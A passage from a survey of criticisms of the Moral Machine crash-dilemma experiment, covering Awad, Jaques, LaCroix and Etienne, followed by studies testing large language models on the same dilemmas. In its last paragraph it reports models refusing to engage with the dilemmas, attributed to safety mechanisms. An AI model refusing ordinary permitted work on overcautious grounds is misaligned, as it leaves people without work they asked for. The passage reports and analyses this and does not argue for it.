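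Awad, Levine and colleagues give a later, more careful defence in *Computational ethics* (2022). They borrow reflective equilibrium from moral philosophy, a method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A popular judgment can therefore be rejected. They also consider programming machines with what the public would believe if it were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. In work on kidney allocation, researchers first ask people which features of a patient are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then measure how much weight people give to each relevant feature.

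This largely answers Jaques's complaint about bias. It does less to answer her main complaint, because even an unbiased person would still be looking at a single crash. However, the framework also includes a stage for checking a system's effects on society. In one of its examples, an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health turns out to disadvantage poorer people, who tend to have more illnesses, so the designers revise it. This is effectively structural analysis, but it comes after someone has drafted the rule, whereas Jaques would start with that analysis.

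### LaCroix and Etienne

Travis LaCroix argues that machine ethicists make a category mistake when they use moral dilemmas as benchmarks, standard tests that score a machine's answers. Philosophers use thought experiments like the trolley problem to bring out conflicting intuitions and look for an explanation, and these dilemmas have no right answer by design. A high score would show only that a car's answers match the average respondent's. LaCroix accepts that the Moral Machine data would suit someone who wanted to measure only social acceptability.

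The philosopher Hubert Etienne makes a broader attack, which Rigley (2022) summarizes in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, named after Etienne's paper. Etienne objects that the voters were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave their first reactions without reasoning about them. Adding up uninformed beliefs, he argues, does not turn them into knowledge. He also argues that cars are not moral agents, so nobody is clearly responsible if they make ethical decisions, and that human drivers should keep making those decisions. Rigley finds the case against relying on the survey strong but the wider case against autonomous vehicles less compelling.

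A more representative and better-informed public would meet part of Etienne's objection, and LaCroix's would be much weaker if we somehow learned that the public is always right about individual crashes. Neither change would satisfy Jaques, whose paper adds the point that a correct answer about one crash can still make a bad rule. Her position is also easier to act on than Etienne's, because a driverless car has to follow some rule. Even "brake and stay in lane" is a rule, and some people will do worse under it than others.

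### Language models and the same dilemmas

It is hard to tell how much influence Jaques's paper has had. A post on an Italian university's mailing list, *Why the Moral Machine is a monster* (2019), shared it two days after the conference and drew no replies. The debate didn't move on as she hoped. Hölzer, of the Hamburg University of Technology, writes that the literature still focuses on crashes in which a car must distribute unavoidable harm.

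Researchers have since begun putting the dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of these models on up to 10,000 scenarios each. Takemoto, who does not cite Jaques, measured how far each of the nine factors swayed a model's choices and calculated the overall distance between those nine numbers and the public's. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering also had numbers closer to the public's, especially the smaller models.

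Takemoto uses "alignment" to mean agreement with the average respondent, not with a universal moral standard. Jaques's objection doesn't affect the work as a study of how closely models match human opinion, but it does apply where Takemoto treats a closer match as a sign of more reliable moral judgment and recommends larger or reasoning models where ethical failures would have serious consequences. A model that matched the public on eight factors and gave no weight to age, as the German commission requires, would be at a distance of about 0.49 from the public, all of it a penalty for not discriminating by age.

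A language model is also a policy in Jaques's sense. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so even a slight preference for executives over homeless people could affect many decisions if companies used the model to make them.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to engage with the dilemmas in initial testing, and attributes this to built-in safety mechanisms. A safety mechanism is not a structural analysis, but Jaques also wants people to refuse the choice as presented. Under Takemoto's measure, a refusal earns no credit, because an answer is valid only if it picks one of the two outcomes.
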